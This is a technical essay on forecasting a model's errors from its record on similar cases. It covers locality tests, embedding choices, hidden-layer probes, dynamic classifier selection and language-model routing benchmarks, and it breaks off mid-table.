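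If the embedding had reflected the physics, the five statements with the Celsius mistake would have been close together. Instead, each correct statement was close to its own three flawed variants. Suppose every statement's three nearest neighbours are the others with the same wording. Then all three neighbours of a correct statement are wrong, compared with two of the three for a wrong statement. Predicting error from these neighbours therefore gives every correct statement a higher predicted error than any wrong one, for an AUROC of 0.

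Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer deliberately made wording and meaning conflict in this set, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### A test for locality

A developer can measure locality of error directly from the error record:

1. For every case in the record, find its k nearest neighbours among the other cases.
2. Take the cases that the model got wrong and compute $s$, the share of their neighbours that it also got wrong.
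3. Compare $s$ with the base error rate $p_0$, which is about what random pairs would give.
4. Shuffle the errors among the cases, leaving the embeddings in place, and compute $s$ again. A thousand repetitions show how far $s$ strays from $p_0$ by chance.
5. Repeat step 4, but shuffle only within each topic or dataset.

The rate at which neighbours share an outcome, right or wrong, is hard to interpret when errors are rare. With a base error rate of 0.10, random pairs share an outcome 82% of the time, mostly because the model was right on both. If all the neighbours of every pedestrian photograph had the same lighting as the photograph itself, this rate would rise only to 89%, while the share $s$ would rise from 10% to 46%.

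Rescaling $s$ makes records with different base error rates easier to compare:

$$r = \frac{s - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

This statistic is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than random pairs, and 1 if the model also gets every neighbour of every wrong case wrong. For the photographs it is 0.40. Geographers use a closely related statistic, Moran's I, to measure whether nearby places have similar values.

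The value of $r$ also indicates how much weight the neighbours deserve. If neighbours have the same true error rate, $r$ estimates $\tau^2/(p_0(1-p_0))$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true local error rate. The best prior weight in the shrinkage formula is then

$$m = \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

For the photographs, this gives $m = 1.5$, as before. The developer doesn't have to subtract the variance due to chance, because $r$ compares errors on different cases, and chance affects those independently. If $r$ were only 0.05, $m$ would be 19. Ten neighbours would get about a third of the weight in the forecast, and the base error rate would get the rest.

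#### Why the shuffle is needed

The same case can be a neighbour of many others, so the pairs aren't independent. An ordinary significance test would treat thousands of pairs as separate observations and overstate the evidence. Shuffling avoids this because it keeps the neighbour relations and moves only the errors. In a record of 1,000 photographs with k = 10 and 100 errors, most shuffles would give an $s$ between about 0.08 and 0.12. If the observed value were higher than the values from all 999 shuffles, the p-value would be 0.001.

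A low p-value doesn't mean the locality is strong enough to be useful. With a very large record, an $r$ of 0.01 can be statistically significant, but $m$ would be 99.

Near-duplicates should be removed from the record first. Ten frames of the same street corner will usually share an outcome, which raises $r$ even if the embedding doesn't help with streets the car hasn't visited. If a language model's answers vary between attempts, it is also better to store the share of wrong answers over several attempts and measure the correlation in that share between neighbours.

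#### Coarse and fine locality

An embedding can pass the overall shuffle test just by grouping cases by topic. Suppose half of a language model's record is mathematics, with a 40% error rate, and half is history, with a 5% error rate. Suppose also that errors are random within each subject, and that each case's neighbours come from its own subject. The base error rate is then 22.5%, but $s$ is 36%, so the embedding easily passes the test.

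Shuffling within subjects also gives 36%. All the locality therefore comes from the difference between mathematics and history, and a developer could forecast just as well from the error rate in each subject. The embedding adds information only if the observed $s$ is higher than the value from shuffling within subjects.

Coarse locality, where similarity reflects only a question's subject, is still useful if the questions have no subject labels and new ones come from the same subjects. It won't help predict which of two mathematics questions a model will get wrong, and it may mislead on questions from a new subject. Many favourable results for embeddings, including those from choosing between language models, come from tests that mix several datasets, so they should also be checked within each dataset.

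### Similarity within a single exam problem

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer's main study is close to a within-topic test. They took 992 handwritten solutions to four problems from a university thermodynamics exam, about 250 per problem, and compared only solutions to the same problem. If an embedding reflects what makes a solution right or wrong, similar solutions should have similar marks.

A language model converted the handwriting into text without grading or correcting it. It did this in five ways, from a literal transcription to a structured description with separate headings for formulas, numerical work, diagrams and apparent method. The researchers then computed nine kinds of embedding. Seven came from general text encoders, including compressed versions of the same network, and two came from the last hidden layer of language models specialised for mathematics.

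Researchers computed the similarity of the embeddings and the difference in marks for each pair of solutions. The highest rank correlation between similarity and closeness of marks was 0.198. Even the most similar pairs differed in marks by about as much, on average, as random pairs.

The best result came from the larger mathematical model, but this is weak evidence that its hidden layer is the best choice, because the ten best combinations all had correlations between 0.177 and 0.198. The form of the text made a clearer difference, since no embedding of the literal transcription did better than 0.142. Describing the method and the diagrams in words seems to give the encoder more useful information, which suggests that a developer might do better by embedding a description of a case than its raw text.

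Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer also tried centring, which means subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosine. Solutions to the same problem share much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings point in roughly the same direction. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes it to −1. Centring brought out differences between solutions, but not always the ones that matter. On the Carnot statements, it made the grouping by wording more obvious.

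Grouping the solutions gave a similar result. The best method put 73% of them in groups of at least five, but the highest and lowest marks within a group still differed by about seven points on average, even though the number of groups was chosen using the marks.

This evidence is indirect because it comes from students' marks for written answers rather than a model's errors on questions. Total marks are also a rough measure of what went wrong, since two students can lose the same number of points for unrelated reasons. That would weaken the correlation even if the embedding grouped identical mistakes perfectly. Still, among solutions to one exam problem, which are very alike in subject, similarity carried little information about correctness.

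Asking a language model to compare the solutions directly might work better, but 250 solutions would require 31,125 pairwise comparisons. An error forecast would need far fewer, since the language model could compare the query case with only the 50 or so nearest stored cases and pick out those that pose the same difficulty.

### Which space to measure distance in

A developer can measure distance in several spaces, and each makes some failures hard to see.

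| Space | Two cases are close when | Failures it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen descriptors | They have similar ratings or counts | Those with a cause that nobody listed |
| Separate general encoder | They have similar subjects and wording | Those that depend on the number of steps or one small word |
| The model's hidden layers | The model processes them similarly | Those due to a detail that the model ignores |
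| Feature attributions | The same features push the prediction the same way | Those where the right answer depends on an unused feature |
| Gradients | They would change the model similarly in training | Confident mistakes |

#### Hand-chosen descriptors

If long questions or negations cause errors, the simplest approach is to count words and negations and use those counts to measure the distance between cases. Knowing what to count is difficult, but feature-selection methods such as ReliefF can help by picking descriptors that differ between nearby cases with different outcomes.

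*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used 19 numbers to describe each question given to language models. GPT-4o rated the question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Most scales measured what the question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science, and the others measured how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. The nineteenth number was the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. GPT-4o's ratings were close to the ratings five people agreed on, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 depending on the scale.

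Error rates changed in an orderly way along these scales. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a 50% chance of success on questions that demanded a level of about 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and no higher level on any other scale. It did better at lower levels and worse at higher ones. Questions with similar ratings should therefore have similar error rates, at least along a single scale.

The study then trained three kinds of predictor for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The first was a random forest that used the 19 numbers, the second was a random forest that used an embedding of the question, and the third was a language model fine-tuned on the questions' text. The table shows each predictor's average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate of the 15 language models.

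| Where the test questions came from | Ratings | Embedding | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that were also in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the embedding did almost as well as the ratings. On new benchmarks, it did slightly worse than chance, as we would expect if it had mostly identified which benchmark a question came from. For GPT-4o, the embedding's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.398, while the ratings' AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.826.

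An AUROC well below 0.5 is odd, and the way the test was set up could explain part of it. When an easy benchmark is left out, the remaining questions are harder on average, so a predictor with no useful information will forecast too high an error rate for the easy one. If the forecasts for all the left-out benchmarks were scored together, this alone would push the AUROC below 0.5.

The ratings were also better calibrated. The average gap between forecast and actual success rates was 0.011 on familiar tasks and 0.037 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.032 and 0.114 for the embedding.

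This comparison puts embeddings at an unfair disadvantage because the study used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and averaged the lists over the question. Averaging discards word order, and a phrase like "all but" hardly changes the average. A modern encoder might have done better. The fine-tuned language model is a stronger competitor because it can use the whole text, but it also did worse than the ratings on new tasks and benchmarks.

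The ratings look well suited to a plain neighbour average, although neither random forest is one. A forest with only the six most useful scales did nearly as well as one with all 19 numbers, and a moderately sized record can still contain close neighbours in six dimensions. *Scales++* (2025) already uses 16 of the ratings as an embedding, though its purpose is to choose a small set of questions for testing a model.

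Demand ratings describe what makes a question hard for any solver. They are less likely to reveal a weakness specific to one model, such as misreading tables with merged cells. The two crate questions would probably get almost the same ratings.

#### The model's own hidden layers

The hidden-layer activations of the model under study reflect how it processes a case, but whether this helps predict an error depends on the error's source. If the model ignores the words "all but", its activations will be nearly the same for both crate questions. Each question's neighbours will then include both ordinary questions, which the model gets right, and "all but" questions, which it gets wrong. If the two types are equally common, the estimated chance of error will be 0.5 for both crate questions. This is a useful warning, but a separate encoder that represents the phrase could distinguish the two types.

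Similarity in the model's own layers matches its errors better than similarity in a general encoder when the model relies on a cue that the encoder would discard. The X-ray model that did worse on patients without a chest drain may well represent drains in its hidden layers. X-rays of patients without drains could then lie close together in those layers, even if a general image encoder grouped the X-rays by body shape.

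In chemistry, hidden layers have worked well for measuring distance from the training data. *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery* (2019) measured how far a new compound lay from known ones in a network's latent space, the space formed by one of its hidden layers. Tightening the limit on this distance brought the predicted errors for the remaining compounds below the training error. Janet, Duan and colleagues report that the measure outperformed widely used uncertainty estimates for both organic and inorganic compounds, and that it requires no extra computation as models become more complex.

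The older alternative is to compare molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of the small structures they contain. The Tanimoto distance between two molecules is 1 minus the number of structures they share divided by the number found in either. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification in deep learning-based QSAR regression* uses both Tanimoto and latent distance, and argues that latent distance is highly meaningful when the network has extracted the features that matter for the task. That condition is a problem when predicting errors, since the network may be wrong about a molecule because it missed such a feature.

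Janet and colleagues found that errors tend to be larger far from the training data. This also isn't evidence of locality, because it doesn't show that the model makes similar errors on neighbouring compounds.

For language models, the best evidence that hidden layers contain information about errors comes from probes, small networks trained to predict something from the numbers inside a larger one. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model had written anything, how often it would answer a question wrongly. They drew ten answers to each question and trained the probe on the share that were wrong. They tested this on three sets of questions and five models with up to 9 billion parameters.

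A language model computes a separate list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the question. The simplest probe averaged these lists. A better one learned how much weight to give each token, and its AUROC was up to 0.23 higher on some combinations of model and question set. This may be because the answer to a question like the one about crates depends on two words, which a plain average dilutes. A neighbour lookup that uses the average hidden state as its embedding has the same problem.

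The middle layers were consistently the most informative. The simplest probe used the last layer, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Both probes with learned weights did better than the question's length alone or the model's own estimate of its confidence. Training on the share of wrong answers instead of a single outcome usually helped. The largest gain, on one question set, raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780, but in other cases it hardly changed.

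Probes learn which directions in a hidden layer matter, while ordinary distance weights them all equally. A probe's success therefore shows that the information is present, but an average over neighbours may not be able to use it. Probes may also learn patterns specific to one dataset. Miftakhova and Zaytsev cite work by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which error detectors trained on hidden states didn't generalize to other datasets.

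#### Hidden layers in robots

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, studied robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, a probe uses 6,144 numbers from a hidden layer to estimate whether the robot is about to fail. The numbers are made up of separate averages for two cameras and the instruction. The probe gets a new set at every step, which raises the question of which moment to store.

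Earlier detectors often learned from every step of a failed attempt. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that this teaches a detector to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a cup the robot has already dropped. They therefore trained the probe only on the steps before the failure. On unfamiliar tasks, the area under the probe's early-detection curve was up to 30% larger than that of the strongest other learned detector.

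The same precaution applies to a record of stored successes and failures. If the record includes embeddings from after the cup has fallen, a new attempt will resemble the recorded failures only when it is too late to stop. The 30% figure comes from comparing trained detectors with one another, so it doesn't show how well distance to stored successes and failures would detect failures in the same layer.

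The probe was also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues set its alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, it stayed within both limits in every run where they could certify the threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, it stayed within the false-alarm limit in only 40% to 86% of such runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the other detectors.

#### Attributions and gradients

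An attribution method divides a prediction among the input features. Two cases are then close if the same features contributed similar amounts, even if the inputs look different. Comparing attributions could reveal reliance on a spurious cue. Suppose a model gives two X-rays the same high score for collapsed lung, one because of a chest drain and the other because the collapse is visible. Their attributions would be far apart despite the equal scores.

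Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, work out such a distance for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up separate evidence from each feature. With two classes, the contribution of a feature whose value is $v$ is

$$w\,\bigl(\ln P_1(v) - \ln P_0(v)\bigr),$$

where $w$ is the feature's weight, and $P_1(v)$ and $P_0(v)$ are the probabilities of that value in class 1 and class 0. The distance between two cases is the sum of the absolute differences in their contributions.

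Shapley values are a widely used kind of attribution. For this classifier, a feature's Shapley value in a given case is its contribution minus its average contribution. The average is the same for every case, so it cancels when we subtract one case from another. The distance between two cases' Shapley values therefore equals the distance between their contributions.

The log-odds of the prediction are the sum of the contributions and a constant. The log-odds of two cases therefore differ by no more than the distance between them, so close neighbours always get similar predictions.

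That guarantee covers shared predictions, but not shared errors. For example, the classifier might give two loan applicants each a 90% chance of repaying, for the same reasons. If only one repays, the classifier was right about one and wrong about the other, even though the distance between them is zero. Lemaire and Clérot compared several distances on 12 datasets by using each distance to classify cases from their neighbours. This tests whether neighbours belong to the same class, but not whether the classifier makes similar errors on them.

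Gradients give another distance. The gradient for a case describes how each of the model's parameters would change if the model trained on that case. Computing it requires a right answer, which the query case doesn't have, so a developer would normally use the predicted answer instead. For the last layer of a typical classifier, the gradient is then

$$G(x) = \bigl(p(x) - \hat y(x)\bigr)\,h(x)^{\top},$$

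where $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer, $p(x)$ lists the predicted probabilities, and $\hat y(x)$ has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere.

With two classes, the last-layer gradient scales the hidden layer by 0.4 when the model is 60% confident and by 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Very confident predictions therefore all have gradients near zero, which puts them close together in Euclidean distance whether they are right or wrong. Cosine distance ignores length, so with two classes it depends only on the predicted class and the direction of the hidden layer. If last-layer gradients do better than the hidden layer in a locality test, the developer should check whether the improvement comes only from confidence or the predicted class.

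### Written mistakes and the inputs that cause them

Some researchers embed the mistakes themselves. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 student answers to school mathematics exams and another 224 from language models told to write like students. They cut out the passages that contained mistakes, 278 from the students and 328 from the models, and embedded them. The models' mistakes varied in only a few directions of the embedding and were much less diverse than the students' mistakes.

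These clusters group descriptions of mistakes, so they don't show that a language model's errors can be predicted from similar cases. A forecast needs clusters of questions that the model gets wrong. A dropped minus sign looks much the same in a problem about falling objects and one about bank interest, so the two mistakes can be close together in the embedding even though the questions are far apart. One type of question can also lead to several unrelated mistakes. A developer could embed the model's answer to a new question, but nobody knows which passage contains a mistake until someone has checked it.

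The distinction changes when the model under study is a grader, because the answers are then its inputs. Mao and colleagues asked four language models to mark both sets of answers. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' answers and 12.8% of the machine-written ones, and the other graders also did worse on the students' answers. The graders' errors would therefore cluster to some extent in an embedding that separates student writing from machine writing.

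Rewriting the answers in a different style didn't close the gap, so wording is probably not the only cause. A developer should also shuffle within groups here, because an embedding might distinguish students' answers from machines' answers perfectly and still not indicate which students' answers the grader will misjudge.

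## Choosing between models by their accuracy on neighbouring cases

A developer who has several models can use local error estimates to choose between them. This can work even when the estimates are inaccurate, because the choice depends only on which estimate is lowest. Suppose two models are wrong on 30% and 20% of cases like the query case, but the neighbours happen to be easy, so the estimates are 20% and 10%. The developer would still choose the second model, which is the better one.

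Since the 1990s, researchers have chosen between classifiers by their accuracy on neighbouring cases, a method called dynamic classifier selection. They can use the same calculation to choose which of several language models should answer a question.

### Dynamic classifier selection

Woods, Bowyer and Kegelmeyer (1996), in *Combination of Multiple Classifiers Using Local Accuracy Estimates*, estimated each classifier's accuracy in a small region around the query case and used only the most accurate one's answer. On mammogram data, this did better than other then-recent ways of combining classifiers. The journal version by Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997) added supporting results from five real datasets.

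*Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring* (2020) credits the 1997 paper with two measures. Overall local accuracy is the share of the neighbours that the classifier got right, which is 1 minus the local error estimate with equal weights. Local class accuracy uses only some of the neighbours. As *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) defines it, one takes the neighbours whose right answer is the class that the classifier predicts for the query case, and counts the share of them it got right:

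$$\text{LCA}_m(x) = \frac{\left|\{\, i \in N_k(x) : y_i = f_m(x) \text{ and } f_m(x_i) = y_i \,\}\right|}{\left|\{\, i \in N_k(x) : y_i = f_m(x) \,\}\right|}$$

Here $f_m$ is classifier $m$. A classifier may recognise pedestrians well and empty streets badly, and only one of those skills matters for a given answer.

A later family of rules, KNORA (k-nearest oracles), can keep several classifiers and let them vote. KNORA-Eliminate keeps only those that were right on every neighbour. If no classifier was, it drops the furthest neighbour and tries again. KNORA-Union gives a vote to every classifier that was right on at least one neighbour.

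#### An example with three classifiers

Suppose three classifiers have to judge a photograph taken at dusk. It has seven neighbours, numbered from the nearest. Numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 show a pedestrian and the others don't.

| Classifier | Answer for the dusk photograph | Neighbours it got right | Overall local accuracy | Local class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4/7 | 4/4 |
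| B | No pedestrian | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6/7 | 2/3 |
| C | Pedestrian | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5/7 | 3/4 |

B has the highest overall local accuracy, so a system that selects by that measure answers "no pedestrian". A has the highest local class accuracy, and selecting by that measure gives "pedestrian". No classifier was right on all seven neighbours, or on the nearest six or five, but C was right on the nearest four, so KNORA-Eliminate uses C's answer, "pedestrian".

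A's perfect local class accuracy is misleading because A answered "pedestrian" for all seven neighbours, so it couldn't have missed a pedestrian. A better measure would be each classifier's accuracy on the neighbours to which it gave the same answer as it gives now. A was right on four of its seven "pedestrian" answers, C on three of four, and B on both of its "no pedestrian" answers, so this measure would choose B. *Cost-sensitive Hierarchical Clustering for Dynamic Classifier Selection* (2020) describes local class accuracy only as the accuracy for the predicted class, which could mean either measure.

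B also leads C in overall local accuracy by just one photograph. The problem gets worse with more classifiers. If a pool contains 100 classifiers that are each right on 80% of cases like these, about 21 will be right on all seven neighbours by chance. Picking the classifier with the highest local accuracy therefore favours lucky ones, so the winner's local error estimate will usually be too low to serve as a forecast.

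#### Why noisy neighbourhoods limited the gains

*A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter* (Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren, 2018) tested KNORA-Eliminate on nine datasets, with ten simple classifiers and seven neighbours. The method was compared with a vote of all ten classifiers, with classifying each case from its neighbours' labels alone, and with a perfect chooser, or oracle, which picks a classifier that is right whenever there is one. The table shows the accuracy on four of the datasets.

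| Dataset | Neighbours' labels | Vote of all ten | KNORA-Eliminate | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 65.8% | 62.8% | 63.9% | 90.1% |
| Banana (artificial) | 90.3% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Image segmentation | 85.7% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 90.0% |
| Vehicle | 72.4% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 96.8% |

KNORA-Eliminate beat the simple vote on only four of the nine datasets. On six of the nine, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of that obtained by predicting from the neighbours' labels. Cruz and his co-authors conclude that the quality of the neighbourhood limits how well dynamic selection can work. The vehicle data are an exception, because selection was almost nine points more accurate there than the neighbours' labels.

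They attribute this to mislabelled or untypical cases near the query case. A classifier that gets such a case right has probably overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks of its training data, yet the rule ranks it above classifiers that learned the general pattern.

They tried two remedies. The first is a filter that removes every stored case that its own neighbours would misclassify. The second adjusts the distance to each stored case by dividing it by that case's distance to the nearest case of another class. Cases close to a class boundary then count as further away, so the rule selects them less often. Together the remedies significantly improved accuracy on five datasets. On image segmentation, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 88.7% when the filter consulted one neighbour, but only to 63.9% when it consulted three.

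The filter would harm error forecasts because classifiers often misclassify cases surrounded by cases of another class. Removing these cases from an error record would make difficult regions look safe.

The gap between a real selection rule and the perfect chooser overstates how much selection could achieve. A perfect chooser among ten classifiers that guess at random between two classes would be 99.9% accurate, although no real rule could do better than 50%.

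Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2018) found more favourable results in a larger comparison, *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, which tested 18 selection methods on 30 datasets with 100 classifiers. Classifying from seven neighbours' labels gave an average accuracy of 77.4%. Selecting classifiers by overall local accuracy gave 79.9%, by local class accuracy 79.6%, by KNORA-Eliminate 80.4% and by KNORA-Union 81.7%. Since almost any classifier will be right on at least one of seven neighbours, KNORA-Union is close to a vote of the whole pool. Its lead over the stricter rules suggests that much of the benefit came from voting.

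Selection helped most where the neighbours' labels were misleading. When about 70% of the neighbours belonged to a different class from the query case, their labels gave the right answer about 5% of the time, while the best selection methods were right more than half the time. The 5% figure is almost inevitable, because a majority vote among such neighbours nearly always gives the wrong class. Still, the result shows that classifiers' errors on the neighbours can be more useful than the neighbours' labels. A classifier whose decision boundary runs correctly through a mixed neighbourhood classifies all the neighbours correctly, whatever their labels.

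The best results came from combining local accuracy with other signals. In *META-DES*, Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues (2018) trained a second classifier to predict whether each member of the pool would be right. Its inputs included the member's results on the neighbours and its confidence on the query case. Accuracy with this method was 83.2% in the comparison on 30 datasets. But in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018) found that accuracy was lower on all eleven datasets when the second classifier had been trained on a different dataset. On sonar signals, it fell from 79.7% to 53.1%.

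### Routing questions to language models

Routers usually choose a language model before any candidate has tried to answer the question. Sending easy questions to a small model saves money, and sending specialised ones to a suitable model may improve the answers.

Neighbour lookup is one of the simplest routers. The record is a table with a row for each stored question and a column for each model, showing whether the model answered correctly. For a new question, the router finds the k nearest stored questions once, averages each model's column over those rows, and picks the model with the best average. If cost matters, the router maximizes

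$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat p_m(x) - \lambda\, c_m,$$

where $\hat p_m(x)$ is model $m$'s accuracy on the neighbours, $c_m$ is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a large model was right on 90% of the neighbours at a cost of 1, and a small one was right on 80% at a cost of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the large model wins by 0.805 to 0.755. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the small one wins by 0.62 to 0.52.

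#### Li's comparison

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared neighbour lookup with trained routers on ten collections of text questions and models. The score was the area under a curve of performance against cost, scaled to a maximum of 100. Choosing at random scored 40.35 on average, and choosing perfectly scored 64.91.

Neighbour lookup averaged 49.23 with ten neighbours and 52.68 with 100. With 100, it beat several elaborate neural networks, including one that treats questions and models as a graph (51.82). A linear router, about the simplest kind to train, scored 53.14. It beat neighbour lookup on eight of the ten collections, but usually by less than a point. On questions that combined pictures and text, neighbour lookup scored slightly higher, at 72.12 against 71.68.

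Li also trained each router on one dataset and tested it on others. Neighbour lookup with 100 neighbours lost 2.63 points compared with its score on familiar questions. The linear router lost 3.33, and other trained routers lost up to 6.67. Li attributes the lookup's smaller loss to its ability to adapt to new questions by using the most relevant stored ones.

Neighbour lookup's advantage on unfamiliar questions may instead come from falling back on the model that is best overall, which is a sensible default. When no stored question resembles the new one, the 100 nearest are a rather arbitrary sample, so each model's average over them will be close to its average over the whole record. The advantage was tiny in any case, with 73.91 for neighbour lookup and 73.70 for the linear router.

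#### What the correlations measure

Li attributes the success of neighbour lookup to locality, which he defines as the property that any given model's scores on two questions closer than some distance $\delta$ differ by less than a limit $\epsilon(\delta)$, which shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. Li proves that the number of stored questions needed grows as $(1/\delta)^d$ in an embedding of intrinsic dimension $d$, and estimates that the text embeddings have dimensions of about 2 to 28. At 28, halving $\delta$ would require about 268 million times as many questions, so the theorem supports neighbour lookup only at the low end of that range.

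The evidence for locality is that models' scores on two questions tend to agree less the farther apart the questions are. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and −0.875 for GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. Each figure comes from a single dataset, so it doesn't merely reflect differences between subjects. But these correlations are much weaker evidence about a single model's errors than they appear to be.

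One reason is that Li grouped the pairs of questions into bins by distance and calculated the correlation across bins rather than individual pairs. Averaging within a bin removes most of the scatter. Suppose the correlation for individual pairs is only −0.05, so that distance barely helps predict whether a particular pair will agree. With 5,000 independent pairs in each bin, the correlation across bins would be about −0.96. A strong correlation across bins shows a consistent trend, but the trend may be too slight to help with any one question.

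The other reason is that Li measured agreement between each pair of questions by correlating their scores across all the models. Suppose four models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on one question and 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. The correlation is 1 because the models come in the same order with the same gaps. Yet every model scored 0.4 lower on the second question, so its score on one question would have been a bad forecast of its score on the other.

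A router only has to pick the best model, so this kind of agreement is the right thing to measure for it. Measuring agreement doesn't test the definition, which concerns one model's score on two questions. A developer who wants to forecast a single model's errors would need to run the shuffle test on that model.

### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (by Lu, Zhang and colleagues) is a larger comparison, with 21 routers, six encoders and five benchmarks. Neighbour lookup ranked between first and third on every benchmark. Its average accuracy across the five was 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best trained router. The differences among the top five routers on each benchmark were not statistically significant. When cost also counted, neighbour lookup had the best score on two benchmarks.

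Even the best combination of router and encoder, though, was 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect chooser, depending on the benchmark.

The paper's explanation is that routers mostly learn how strong each model is overall and little about which model suits a particular question. The paper cites similar evidence from Lai and Ye (2026), who found that trained routers tend to settle on a few models.

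#### Comparison with a fixed choice

The obvious test of this explanation is to compare the routers with a fixed ranking of the models that ignores the question. Neither paper includes such a ranking in its main results. Li's table compares the routers with a random choice and a perfect chooser. *The Routing Plateau* reports only that the perfect chooser beats the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, without a figure for each benchmark.

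Its detailed results do allow an estimate. On RouterBench, one of the five benchmarks, two routers of different designs scored exactly 80.27% with several encoders, as they would if they sent every question to the same model. The 11.4-point gap between that score and the perfect chooser's matches the smallest gap reported for the best single model. Similar repeated scores on the other benchmarks give the estimates in this table.

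| Benchmark | Models | Probable accuracy of a fixed choice | Neighbour lookup | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 92% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 67.3% | 68.4% | 83% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 81.1% | 82.1% | 95% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 84.8% | 86.8% | 98% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | about 61% | 67.2% | 98% |

If these estimates are right, the explanation is almost literally true of RouterBench, where looking at the question gains about a tenth of a point. It is too strong for EmbedLLM, where neighbour lookup gains about six points and closes about a sixth of the gap. EmbedLLM's pool of 112 models is more likely to include specialists, and recognising a question's subject may be enough to use them.

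The routers also disagreed more often than they would have if they all followed the same fixed ranking of models. On CARROT/SPROUT, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of questions. This had little effect on accuracy, because the two chosen models were usually both right or both wrong.

#### Concordance and hard questions

To measure how well a router ranks the models, the study takes every pair of models in which one answered a question correctly and the other didn't. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the router gave the correct model the higher score, with ties counting half.

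A fixed ranking can have a high concordance too. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 50%, independently of each other. Exactly one of them is right on half the questions, and in 90% of those cases it is the stronger model. A router that always ranks the stronger model first therefore has a concordance of 0.90. But if it forecasts the same chance of error for a model on every question, its AUROC for that model's errors is 0.5. A high concordance therefore doesn't show that a router has learned anything about particular questions, or that it could forecast one model's failures.

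The study also looks separately at hard questions. On most benchmarks, these are questions that at most three models in the pool answered correctly, and on EmbedLLM the limit is about 30% of the pool. A perfect chooser gets almost all the hard questions right, so questions that no model answered correctly seem to be excluded.

| Benchmark | Concordance of neighbour lookup | Neighbour lookup on hard questions | Median trained router on hard questions |
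|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 0.768 | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 0.805 | 33.1% | 34.5% |
| R2-Bench | 0.887 | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| Nine-by-30k | 0.665 | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 0.680 | 44.4% | 42.9% |

Training gave no clear advantage on hard questions. On average, routers chose a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often on hard questions as on the others, and hard questions accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and a perfect chooser. The routers chose each model about as often for hard questions as for the whole set, although the correct answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the models. This pattern fits the view that the routers rely on each model's overall strength.

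But even an ideal router would show much the same pattern. Suppose a strong model answers 70% of questions correctly and a weak one 30%, their successes are independent, and nothing in a question indicates which model will succeed. The ideal router would always use the strong model and be right 70% of the time. A router that knew in advance which answers were correct would reach 79%, because the weak model alone is right on 9% of questions. The ideal router would get all of those questions wrong, and they would look like routing mistakes. It could not avoid them, because "hard" is defined by the models' answers, which no router can see beforehand.

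#### Luck in the answers

A perfect chooser also benefits from luck. If nine models each guess at a question with four options, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them is right. To measure this effect, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to each of the 5,000 test questions in Nine-by-30k, and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were. The perfect chooser's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which leaves about 93% of its lead over the best router.

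Random variation between attempts therefore explains little of the gap. However, the check doesn't rule out consistent luck. A model that doesn't know the answers but habitually chooses the second option will be right on some questions ten times out of ten, and those successes can't be predicted from what the questions mean.

#### More data and better embeddings

The routers might have needed more examples. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions, tried a larger encoder, and fine-tuned the encoder so that its embeddings suited routing. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight trained routers.

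| Change | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.14% | – |
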